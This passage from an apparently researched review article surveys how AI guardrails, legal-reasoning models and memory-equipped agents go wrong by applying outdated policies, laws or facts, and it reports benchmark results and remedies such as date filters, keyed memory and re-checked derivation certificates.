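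The benchmark has 16 policies of the kinds used in the first stage, and 12 that Song and colleagues held out of training.

| Model | F1, familiar policies | Flip score, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Flip score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| After randomised policies | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| After boundary pairs (PolicyShiftGuard-7B) | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
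| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |

Boundary pairs lowered the flip score on familiar policies by 9 points and raised it on held-out policies by 13, which is a good trade for a platform that expects its policies to change. The gain came from comparing the paired prompts. When Song and colleagues trained on boundary prompts without the comparison, average F1 fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2.

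PolicyShiftGuard is still much less accurate on policies held out of its training (69.9%) than on familiar ones (86.3%). People scored 90% on the held-out policies. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training, scored 78.3% on them, but it was less consistent when the same image needed opposite answers. It also took about six seconds per image, compared with a sixth of a second for PolicyShiftGuard.

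### Falling back on a policy learned in training

Guardrails that ignore the supplied policy tend to apply the one they were trained on. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained under a single policy did well on it but very poorly on unfamiliar ones, and often lost some basic ability to follow instructions. The paper's benchmark, SafeEditBench, applies five policies to the same images, from one that permits almost all expression to one that forbids even a kiss. The share of images that break the policy rises from 0% under the first to 59% under the last. Some policies are deliberately odd, so common sense gives the wrong answer. For instance, a photograph of a couple embracing breaks the strictest policy.

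The training method matters as well as the data. QwenGuard-7B learned from examples organised around nine fixed categories of harm. In Song and colleagues' tests, it scored 32.8 on SafeEditBench, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7. Piao and colleagues trained another model on the same data but rewarded it for judging each image under the supplied policy. It scored 45.6, which made up most of the difference. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7.

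*SingGuard* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, extends policy-conditioned moderation to conversations that mix text and images. The team edited existing rules by widening them, narrowing them or adding exemptions, then recomputed the same example's correct label under each edited rule. The model gives a one-word verdict before it reasons, and the team worried that after writing "unsafe" it might use its reasoning to justify that word instead of checking the rule. In the last stage of training, they rewarded the final answer and left the first word out of the update. On examples with changed rules, the trained model was about 74% accurate, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

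SingGuard achieved this result in its slow mode, which checks the content against each rule in turn before answering. PolicyShiftGuard scored lower when it reasoned first, with an average F1 of 64.6, compared with 76.9 when it answered immediately. This difference may be because SingGuard was trained on more than a million worked examples of reasoning and PolicyShiftGuard on only a few thousand.

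### Changing the labels of past cases

Moderators can also convey a new policy through examples. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. One model turns each post into a structured summary that quotes its most telling phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that moderators have already judged. It discards any that aren't similar enough and gives the new post the most common label among the rest. If none is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, moderators edit the labels in the library without changing the models.

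Lu and colleagues tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had graded at four levels of risk. A policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. Averaged over the four levels, the system's precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. For a fine-tuned model, both fell from about 77% to about 65%. If nobody retrained that model on the revised labels, its drop mainly shows the effect of not updating it, and is weak evidence on whether a library is better than retraining. A general model given the policy without any examples scored about 50% before the revision and 46% after it, so on a subject this subtle, past cases were a much better guide than the wording of the policy.

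The library still takes work to maintain. If the revision affected the same share of the library as of the whole dataset, moderators would have to find and relabel about 8,000 posts. Relabelling also cannot help if the summaries leave out a detail that the new rule depends on. Replacing the text of a rule is much quicker, but the result depends on how well the model interprets the wording.

### Choosing among dated versions of a rule

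A platform moderating today's posts needs its current policy, but a court often needs an older law, because the law in force when people acted generally governs what they did. Similarly, judging whether an American commander followed the *Law of War Manual* in June 2023 requires the text from before the July 2023 revision.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives a German example. An auditor carelessly overlooks serious irregularities in a company's accounts and approves the accounts on 10 March 2020. The company later loses €1.2 million as a result and wants the whole sum back. Working out whether it can recover all of it takes five steps.

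1. Find the legally decisive event. Here it is the faulty audit, not the later loss or the claim.
2. Find the date of that event, which is 10 March 2020.
3. Apply the transition rule, which determines whether a new law reaches back to earlier events. Usually it does not, unless the law provides an exception. The reference answer applies the law in force when the auditor breached his duty.
4. Retrieve the version of the rule that was valid on that date. Section 323 of the German Commercial Code then capped the auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million for a company of this kind.
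5. Decide the case. The company can recover €1 million.

The current version of Section 323 has a cap of €1.5 million. Someone who relied on it would award the full €1.2 million, which is €200,000 too much, even if the rest of their reasoning was correct.

The third step can be much harder than in this case. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. Under the Supreme People's Court's transition rules, the older statutes generally still govern earlier events, but the Code can apply to them if it fills a gap or better protects people's rights. If the parties signed a contract before 2021 and continued to perform it afterwards, the date of the disputed performance matters as well as the date of signing, so two claims under the same contract can fall under different laws.

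### Errors in both directions

Prior and colleagues used a language model to generate 697 questions about German statutes and kept the 312 that legal experts accepted. The training data of the models they tested ended by November 2024, and 115 of the accepted questions depend on amendments that took effect after that month. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter, but an email is now enough.

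Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version in only 14% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 5%. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but many questions have only two possible answers, and none of its legal reasoning earned full marks. It never declined to answer, although it was instructed to decline when it lacked information, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

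Models also make the opposite mistake and apply new law to old events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the Civil Code and half under the older statutes. Models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to identify which legal provisions applied, a task the paper calls Temporal Applicable-Law Determination.

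A model's score is the number of provisions it names in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. Suppose a court applied two old provisions. If the model names one correctly, gives the other in its new version and adds an irrelevant provision, it scores one third. Wrong versions and irrelevant provisions both lower the score, so Huang and colleagues also classified the errors.

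On samples of the judgments, all nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.84 where the Code governed, and between 0.01 and 0.24 where the older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code where the older law governed, and at most 14% came from applying the older law where the Code governed. Newer models did better but had the same bias. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, scored 0.32 on old-law cases and 0.72 on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best old-law score among the newer models, 0.41, and scored 0.68 on new-law cases at the same setting.

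The nine models had the relevant knowledge but had difficulty using it when a case did not prompt them to. When shown a provision on its own, they correctly identified whether it came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about the transition rules.

Korean law shows a similar pattern. In *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), models read a judgment and a description of a legal change, then choose which timing of the act and the trial would produce the same outcome. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time when the new rule governed but only 5% when the old one did (guessing among the four options would give 25%). With slightly more reasoning, its scores rose to 75% and 43%.

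Applying the latest version of a rule that the model knows well could produce errors in both directions. The model would use an outdated version if the rule was amended after training, and it would wrongly apply the current version to events that came before an earlier amendment. This would resemble a guardrail's fallback to its training policy. The German results only partly support this explanation. Prior and colleagues call their evidence of a bias towards recent law mixed, because models answering from memory did not do significantly worse on questions set before late 2014 than on later ones.

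### Hints, web search and date filters

The simplest remedy is to remind the model to think about dates. Huang and colleagues tried a weak hint to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, and a strong hint that added a summary of the transition rules. On old-law cases, the weak hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to about 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.2's in reasoning mode from 0.09 to 0.39, and Claude Opus 4.6's only from 0.01 to 0.11. Even with the strong hint, most scores stayed around or below 0.5.

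These tests used only old-law cases, so they don't show whether the hints also led models to apply old law where the Code governs. A hint that pushed every answer towards older law would have raised the same scores. The gains were generally much larger when models reasoned before answering, which suggests that the hints did prompt some checking of which law applied, but confirming this would take a test on new-law cases.

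Prior and colleagues compared the model's memory with web search and with two systems that use a database of dated statutes. Both systems read the date in the question and keep only the versions valid on that date. One then looks for provisions whose text resembles the question, while the other has the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome. Another language model graded the answers, and a legal expert who scored a sample of 192 largely agreed with it.

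| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Date filter and text similarity | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law amended after training | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law amended after training | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law governs | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older law governs | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

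Web search helped the two Claude models a great deal and the others little or not at all. With web search, scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events. Search engines probably favour current texts, so the model may never retrieve the old ones.

The date filters helped in every row, and accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions. But a filter does not guarantee that the model uses the right text, because the system may retrieve the wrong section or the model may still answer from memory. With the filter and text similarity, Claude Opus 4.5 earned full marks for the version in 73% of its answers on older law, ChatGPT-5.2 in 56% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 48%.

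The filter also skips the first three steps of the auditor example, because it takes its date straight from the question. A real case file contains many dates, such as when the contract, breach, loss and lawsuit occurred. If the system picks the date of the lawsuit, the filter will return the wrong law. Huang and colleagues also point out that filtering by date cannot settle which event is decisive or whether an exception applies.

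### What reading the wrong version costs

The law changes often enough for this to matter in many cases. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. They turned 1,670 decisions into test items and matched each cited section with its text on the date of the decision and today.

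In one item, an insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model awarded the sister the money when given today's text, but refused her claim, as the court had, when given the older text.

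Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this comparison on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave each model the sections the court had relied on, in one version or the other, and graded its answers out of 10 by the Thai Bar's standard. Giving the models today's text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where lawmakers had amended the law and by 0.79 where they had repealed it, which left no current text to provide.

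The averages combine two kinds of amendment with very different results. In 331 of the amended items, only the wording had changed, and using the newer text did not lower the score. In the other 428, the rule itself had changed, and using the newer text lowered the score by 0.45. Checking only section numbers would hardly detect this drop, because models cite much the same sections whichever version they read.

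The wrong text mostly reduced the quality of the reasoning. Models agreed with the court's verdict on 57.6% of amended items when given today's text and 59.2% when given the right text. On repealed items, the right text raised agreement from 53.9% to 58.4%. The models that wrote the best answers tended to lose the most from the wrong text, probably because they follow the text they are given more closely. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed items. The experiment did not include the leading proprietary models, which have far more knowledge of Thai law and might detect that a text does not fit the date.

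When models had to search for the law themselves, limiting the search to texts in force on the decision date raised scores by 0.11 on amended items and 0.47 on repealed ones. Giving models the right sections directly helped more, because the date-limited search found the court's sections only 48% of the time. A search of current law found them 40% of the time.

The test software supplied the decision date, so this experiment also left out the search for the decisive event. The decision date can be the wrong one to use, because in some cases in the repealed group the law was no longer in force by the time the court ruled on it. A filter set to that date could exclude the law that the court applied.

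### When a court changes the rule

A date filter works only if somebody has recorded when each version of a rule stopped applying. Amendments to statutes usually come with dates, but a court can overrule an earlier decision partway through a long opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could identify overruled decisions, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full overruling opinion (median length 17,607 words) and asked which earlier decisions the opinion overruled.

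Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every decision that an opinion overruled in 73% of cases and GPT-5 in 71%, while the other three models did so in between 1% and 33%. The models often listed only one of several overruled decisions, or named one that the opinion only mentioned. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time for overrulings since 1954 but 35% of the time for those before 1882, although the early group had only 17 pairs.

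The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, which it always had. GPT-5 answered correctly 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown". Both models were always right when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the dates alone are enough to answer that.

Newer models may well do better, and the experiment did not test whether models can tell which precedent governs a new dispute. But if a model reads opinions for a database and misses an overruling, a date filter will keep returning the overruled decision as good law. Until models identify overrulings reliably, a person should check the ones they record.

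## Tracking the current state of a person or thing

As the Minab case showed, applying the right rule to an old fact can give the wrong label. AI agents are particularly at risk of this error because they work from long conversations and logs that contain both earlier and later versions of a fact. If a log records that a battalion entered a school in March and left in May, a model asked about the school in June has to use the May entry.

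### Answering with an old value

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines stale binding as answering with an old value of the right variable. Suppose a user's preferred diet changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean. A model that still answers "gluten-free" has made this error. Answering "jazz" would be a different error, confusing diet with music.

In the simplest test, a variable receives several values in turn, scattered among unrelated lines, and the model has to give the latest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the variable had only had one value. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% in 20-line prompts and 70% in 80-line prompts. With eight, accuracy fell to 51% in the shorter prompts and 38% in the longer ones. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. With eight old values, 44% of these errors gave the most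 recent old value, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, so the model was using the order of the updates to some extent.

Later models do much better on this test. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. Over 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so users may not notice them.

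Guo and colleagues also built a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), which includes 1,200 conversations about changing preferences. In one, a user prefers to learn visually, switches to reading, and later remarks that "visual" is no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual" and GPT-4o answered "reading". Qwen gave the old preference 14.8% of the time when such a remark came at least 20 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it was moved to within eight messages. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in either position. Mentioning that a fact is outdated can therefore make a weak model more likely to use it.

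### Reconstructing the state from a long log

More recent models still fail when each update depends on the ones before it. CICM includes logs in which 16 slots each hold one item, such as a parcel in a warehouse. Each of 2,048 operations rotates the contents of two, three or four slots, unless the operation is a test or is cancelled. The model must then name the item that ends up in one of the slots.

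GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Opus gave the wrong item in 13 of its 22 misses and reached its output limit before answering in the other 9. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received a list of the final contents instead.

However, reading the list requires no tracking, so the gap may reflect tracking errors more than reliance on outdated facts. In one failed case, Opus correctly traced the item back through 210 moves and then misread one. A model that misread one move in 300 would trace 250 moves without a mistake only 43% of the time. Opus's wrong answers were all items that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence that it relied on outdated facts, because with 16 items and so many moves, nearly every item would have passed through every slot.

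Saving the state at intervals may help models track it. On four pilot logs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered none of the four questions correctly from the full log, but answered all four correctly when the log included an accurate list of contents before the last 512 operations. Models also handled more ordinary revisions well. In 24 scenarios about bookings and schedules with changing requirements, four reasoning models chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Their other responses were missing or unusable, and none was clearly a wrong decision.

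### How old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues studied why small open models return old values by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value, one of 21 candidates, an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current value only 3% to 6%. The current value was therefore still recoverable from the activations, although a probe cannot show that the model was using it.

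The likely problem is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier position in the text contributes to the next word. Each position gets a score, and a position's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer model in which the probability of copying a value equals its weight. If the current value has score s_c and k old values have scores s₁ to s_k, then, counting only these values,

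P(current) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_k))

If the current value scores 1 and every old value scores 0, the current value contributes e¹ ≈ 2.72 to the sum and each old value contributes 1.

| Old values in the text | Weight on the current value | Combined weight on old values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% |

The current value scores higher than any single old value, but three old values together are enough to outweigh it. This does not fully explain the errors, because the tested models gave their most probable answer. With eight old values, the current one would still be the most probable, at 25% against about 9% for each old value. An error can occur only if an old value scores higher than the current one or later layers add the old values' influence together.

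In one attention head of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, the strongest old value outscored the current one by 0.26 on average when the model answered with an old value. In those cases, the head gave the current value a weight of 0.40 and the old values a combined 0.60. When the model answered correctly, the current value had a weight of 0.75 and outscored the strongest old value by 1.70.

Many models encode distance in the text with repeating waves, so a later value does not always score higher than an earlier one. With a single wave that repeats every 10 positions, for example, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favor of a current value 1 position back over an old value 5 positions back. If both are 5 positions further back, the odds reverse. Real models combine many waves and can learn to track order, but the encoding alone does not ensure that they do.

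Guo and colleagues call the tilt towards old values "attention drift". In Qwen, old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers, but in Llama the difference was 1.2 points and could be zero. In five models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values even when the answer was right, so the shift does not always cause an error. Interventions give the best evidence that attention affects the answer. Removing the attention heads that favoured old values in Pythia corrected 38.4% of its old-value errors, while removing randomly chosen heads corrected 8.7%. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, whose internals are not public.

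### Redirecting attention

Guo and colleagues then tried to correct the answers without retraining. A program finds the current and old values in the conversation, then adds a number β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracts β from those of the old ones. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β). With weights of 0.40 and 0.60 and β = 1, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 4.9, so the current value gets 83% of the total attention on these values.

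When the program adjusted β for each conversation, accuracy rose from 16% to 95% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 47% to 92% in Gemma-2-9B. Across five models, at least 98% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. A fixed β did much worse, raising Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%.

The program has to know the current value before it can redirect attention to it. It finds that value using a fixed list of variables, values and phrasings, so it could answer the question itself. It could also insert a sentence stating the current value, which raised Qwen2.5-14B to 98.5%. This reminder also worked better than redirecting attention in Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, but not in Gemma or the two Llama models. The experiment is good evidence that attention influences which value a model returns, but it doesn't provide a way to find the current fact in ordinary conversation. The method also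 requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models lack.

### Changes that are implied but never stated

People often reveal a change without mentioning the fact it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a cycle route.

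Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. Their benchmark, STALE, has 400 scenarios, each set in a history of 50 conversations with about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) in total. Half are direct conflicts, in which both messages concern the same attribute, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts, in which a change in one attribute undermines another, as when the broken leg disrupts the commute.

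Each scenario comes with three questions. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. A misleading question assumes it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A practical request, such as one for a commute plan for the week, mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, but the correct answer depends on the new one.

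The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four models received the whole history. The last two columns show results for memory systems that store facts and retrieve some of them for GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict, direct question | 92.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
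| Direct conflict, misleading question | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct conflict, practical request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated conflict, direct question | 69.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Propagated conflict, misleading question | 14.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Propagated conflict, practical request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
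| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

The other models that received the history directly (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5) scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results depended heavily on how the question was worded. On direct conflicts, it recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked about it, but it resisted only 30% of the time when a question assumed the fact was still true. An agent is therefore likely to go along with an outdated fact if its user or operator believes it.

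Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, which could mean a move or a trip. For direct questions, the grading allows for this by accepting an answer that the old fact may no longer hold. A language model graded the answers and agreed with people on 95.8% of a sample. On practical requests, it rejected about one in six answers that people accepted, so those scores may be somewhat low.

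These results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. In September, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited 55.2% as the best model's score, and as of early December, no full results are known for the models released since.

### Why search by similarity returns the old fact

Agents with long histories usually store facts and retrieve only those that seem relevant. They convert each stored text and each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This closeness measures whether a text is about the same thing as the question, not whether the text is still true.

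The method is most likely to rank the old fact first when the question repeats it. A request for cycling gear resembles "I enjoy cycling to work" far more than "I broke my leg". In LightMem, the old fact ranked first for 88% of STALE's direct questions and 84% of its misleading ones, while the new fact ranked first for 5% and 8%. For practical requests, which mention neither fact, the old fact ranked first 25.5% of the time.

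Better ranking would not be enough, though. LightMem retrieved the new fact in its top 20 results for 77.5% of the misleading questions, but still answered 99% of those incorrectly. It had rarely revised the old fact when it stored the new one, so the model received both with nothing to indicate which was current.

Similarity also fails when the old and current versions of a fact name the same subject. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's move from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. The old and new statements about his team match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. A standard similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

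Similarity also cannot reliably distinguish an update from a restatement. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. The old and new statements differ by one number, whereas a rephrasing of the old one might change most of its words. In a small set of labelled pairs, contradictions had a slightly higher average similarity to the original statement (0.81) than restatements did (0.80). When a small model answered from memories retrieved by similarity, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time. Yadav develops a competing memory product, but the example does not depend on the product's results.

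### Sorting by date or replacing the old version

The simplest remedy is to take the most similar results and put the newest first. In Murshed's test, this raised the share of questions with the current version on top from 46% to 92.5%. But the old version was usually still among the results, and one of the two models that read them answered less accurately than before. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same first result for every question, but only one also kept old versions. When the text had no dates, keeping the old versions lowered the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 points. These results fit what Guo and colleagues found about old values that stay in view.

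*When Old Facts Return* (2026) points out that sorting everything by date can also push relevant facts down the list. If the system dates documents by when it received them, an old report that someone uploads again will look like the latest news.

Removing the old version when the new one arrives is more effective. The system gives each fact a key, such as "Sagan, team", and replaces any stored fact that has the same key. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a store without keys passed an outdated value to the model in 70.3% of prompts, while a store with keys did so in none of 1,200. *TEPA* (2026) reports that, on another set of simple updates, keeping only the latest version scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for a memory that only added facts.

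Keys work only if the system recognises that two statements are about the same thing. When every statement used the subject's full name, a system that matched names exactly put the current version first for 97% of Murshed's questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 17%. A similar system given a list of short forms reached 78%. The same problem would arise if one report called a school by its name and the next referred to "the building by the naval base".

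### Working out what else has changed

Replacing facts that share a key cannot resolve the broken-leg case, because "health" and "commute" have different keys. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem, a prototype memory system, to look for effects on facts with other keys as soon as new information arrives. It works in four steps.

1. A language model extracts statements about the user's present state and files them in a fixed set of slots, such as health or commute.
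2. The system collects older memories from those slots and from others that the change might affect. For the broken leg, it would search the commute slot as well as the health slot.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, replace it, archive it as stale, or mark the current state as unknown. The last option suits the commute, since the user can't cycle but has not said how they will travel instead.
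4. When a question arrives, the system presents active memories as current and stale ones as history. If the question assumes something stale, the system rejects the assumption.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was largest on misleading questions, all of which GPT-4o-mini got wrong without it, and almost as large on direct questions. CUPMem scored much lower on practical requests, at 32% on direct conflicts and 43% on propagated ones, both below Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full history. The use of GPT-4o-mini may partly explain these low scores. When *TRACE* (2026) ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on some of the propagated conflicts, it scored 75% on practical requests and 80.6% overall, but the scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

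The prototype is also limited by its fixed slots, which suit everyday personal facts, so a system for tracking buildings would need different ones. It costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Each scenario contains only one change, so the benchmark does not test whether a system would restore the cycling memory after the leg healed, or a school's civilian status after troops left.

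Other designs keep the whole estimate of the current state outside the model. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program they could query for where an object might be. Each time the agent searched a place without finding the object, the program ruled that place out and raised the probability of the rest. Access to these estimates improved the agents' performance, although the researchers had written the program by hand for each game. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) goes further by showing the model only the current probabilities and hiding the log, so the model has no old values to attend to. This design improved results on two test tasks, but it needs a mathematical model of how the state changes and what the agent would observe in each state.

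All of these systems need to receive some sign of the change. If the user never mentions the broken leg, the memory about cycling will remain active.

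## Checking the facts again before acting

An agent often receives no notice that a fact in its memory has changed. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to repay a friend for dinner through the payment app Venmo and supplies the friend's phone number. The assistant looks up the number in the contacts app, finds the matching Venmo account, sends the money and saves the account in its memory. Later, the number passes to a different contact. When the user next asks for a payment to that number, the assistant finds the old account in its memory and pays it without repeating the lookup.

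This is a silent change, and better retrieval would not have prevented the error. The memory holds only the old version of the fact, which was true when the assistant wrote it down, so the assistant has to check the contacts app again to find out that it is stale. In Murshed's tests, by contrast, the memory had received both the old and the new version of each fact, so a good system could pick the right one.

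### What silent change does to an agent with a memory

To measure the damage, Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps, including Venmo, Spotify, Gmail and a phone. An agent attempts each task six times and keeps its memory between attempts. The apps' data stay the same in the stable world, but in a matched changed world the researchers edit the database after the third attempt so that the correct answer or recipient is different. The agent receives the same instruction as before, with no notice, error or version number to indicate the change.

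The table gives success rates on 700 of the tasks for three agents that run on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. One has no memory and solves every task from scratch. Another retrieves its most relevant earlier note. The third also retrieves notes, but checks them before using them, by a method described below.

| Agent | Stable world, attempts 1–3 | Stable world, attempts 4–6 | Changed world, attempts 1–3 | Changed world, attempts 4–6 | Effect of the change |
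|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.730 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.689 | −0.03 |
| Retrieval memory | 0.786 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.184 | −0.65 |
| Checked memory | 0.746 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.706 | −0.10 |

The last column is a difference-in-differences. It is the agent's change in success between the early and late attempts in the changed world, minus the same change in the stable world. For retrieval memory, this is (0.184 − 0.784) − (0.834 − 0.786) = −0.648. The stable world is included because an agent with a memory improves with practice. Comparing early and late attempts in the changed world alone would show a fall of 0.600 and miss the improvement that the agent would otherwise have made.

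Retrieval memory was therefore the best of the three before the change and by far the worst after it. In all 1,260 cases where the agent had solved a question before the change, it gave the old answer afterwards. Its success rate rose only from 0.147 on the first attempt after the change to 0.203 on the next two.

On tasks that required an action, the agent with retrieval memory took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying or texting the wrong person, in 849 attempts after the change. The agent without memory took one. The retrieval agent would still rank first by completed tasks alone, with 43.3% compared with 37.1% for the agent without memory and 40.6% for the one with checked memory, because its notes helped it finish within the step limit.

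### Storing an answer with its reasons

Ren and Zhang propose storing each answer with a derivation certificate, a short list of the facts that justified it and the queries that returned them.

1. After solving a task, the agent saves the answer and its certificate. For the dinner payment, the certificate records which contact the phone number belongs to and the contact's Venmo address.
2. When a similar request arrives, a program checks that the saved answer follows from the saved facts. This catches corrupted notes before they do any harm.
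3. The program runs the queries again on the live apps. If f₁, …, f_r are the queries and v₁, …, v_r the saved results, the note passes only if f_j now returns v_j for every j.
4. If the note passes, the agent reuses it. For a payment, it reuses only the recipient and still has to send the money.
5. If any fact differs, the agent solves the task afresh and saves a new certificate.

On the first attempt after the change, the checks rejected all 537 certificates that had become invalid. Across the stable and changed worlds, none of the 4,615 certificates that passed led the agent to submit an outdated answer. Actions on the wrong target after the change fell from 143 to one. When the researchers edited other songs, notes and contacts without affecting the right answer, none of 3,271 checks rejected a valid certificate.

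Running the queries requires no model calls, which keeps the method's resource use low. Ren and Zhang measure resource use in points, with one point for each call to an app, five for each call to the model and one for every thousand tokens. After the change, each success took 163 points with checked memory, 219 with no memory and 379 with retrieval memory. In the stable world, checked memory took slightly more points per success than retrieval memory (87 against 83) and succeeded slightly less often. This was partly because it deleted its note whenever an action task ran out of steps, even if the note was valid.

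Expiry dates are simpler but did worse. In a test on 49 tasks where facts changed at irregular times, an agent that discarded notes after two attempts was right 70% of the time after a change. A version of the certificate method that also tells the model which fact has changed was right 89% of the time, at about half the cost per success. The short expiry discarded many notes that were still valid and kept some that were out of date.

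### What a certificate can miss

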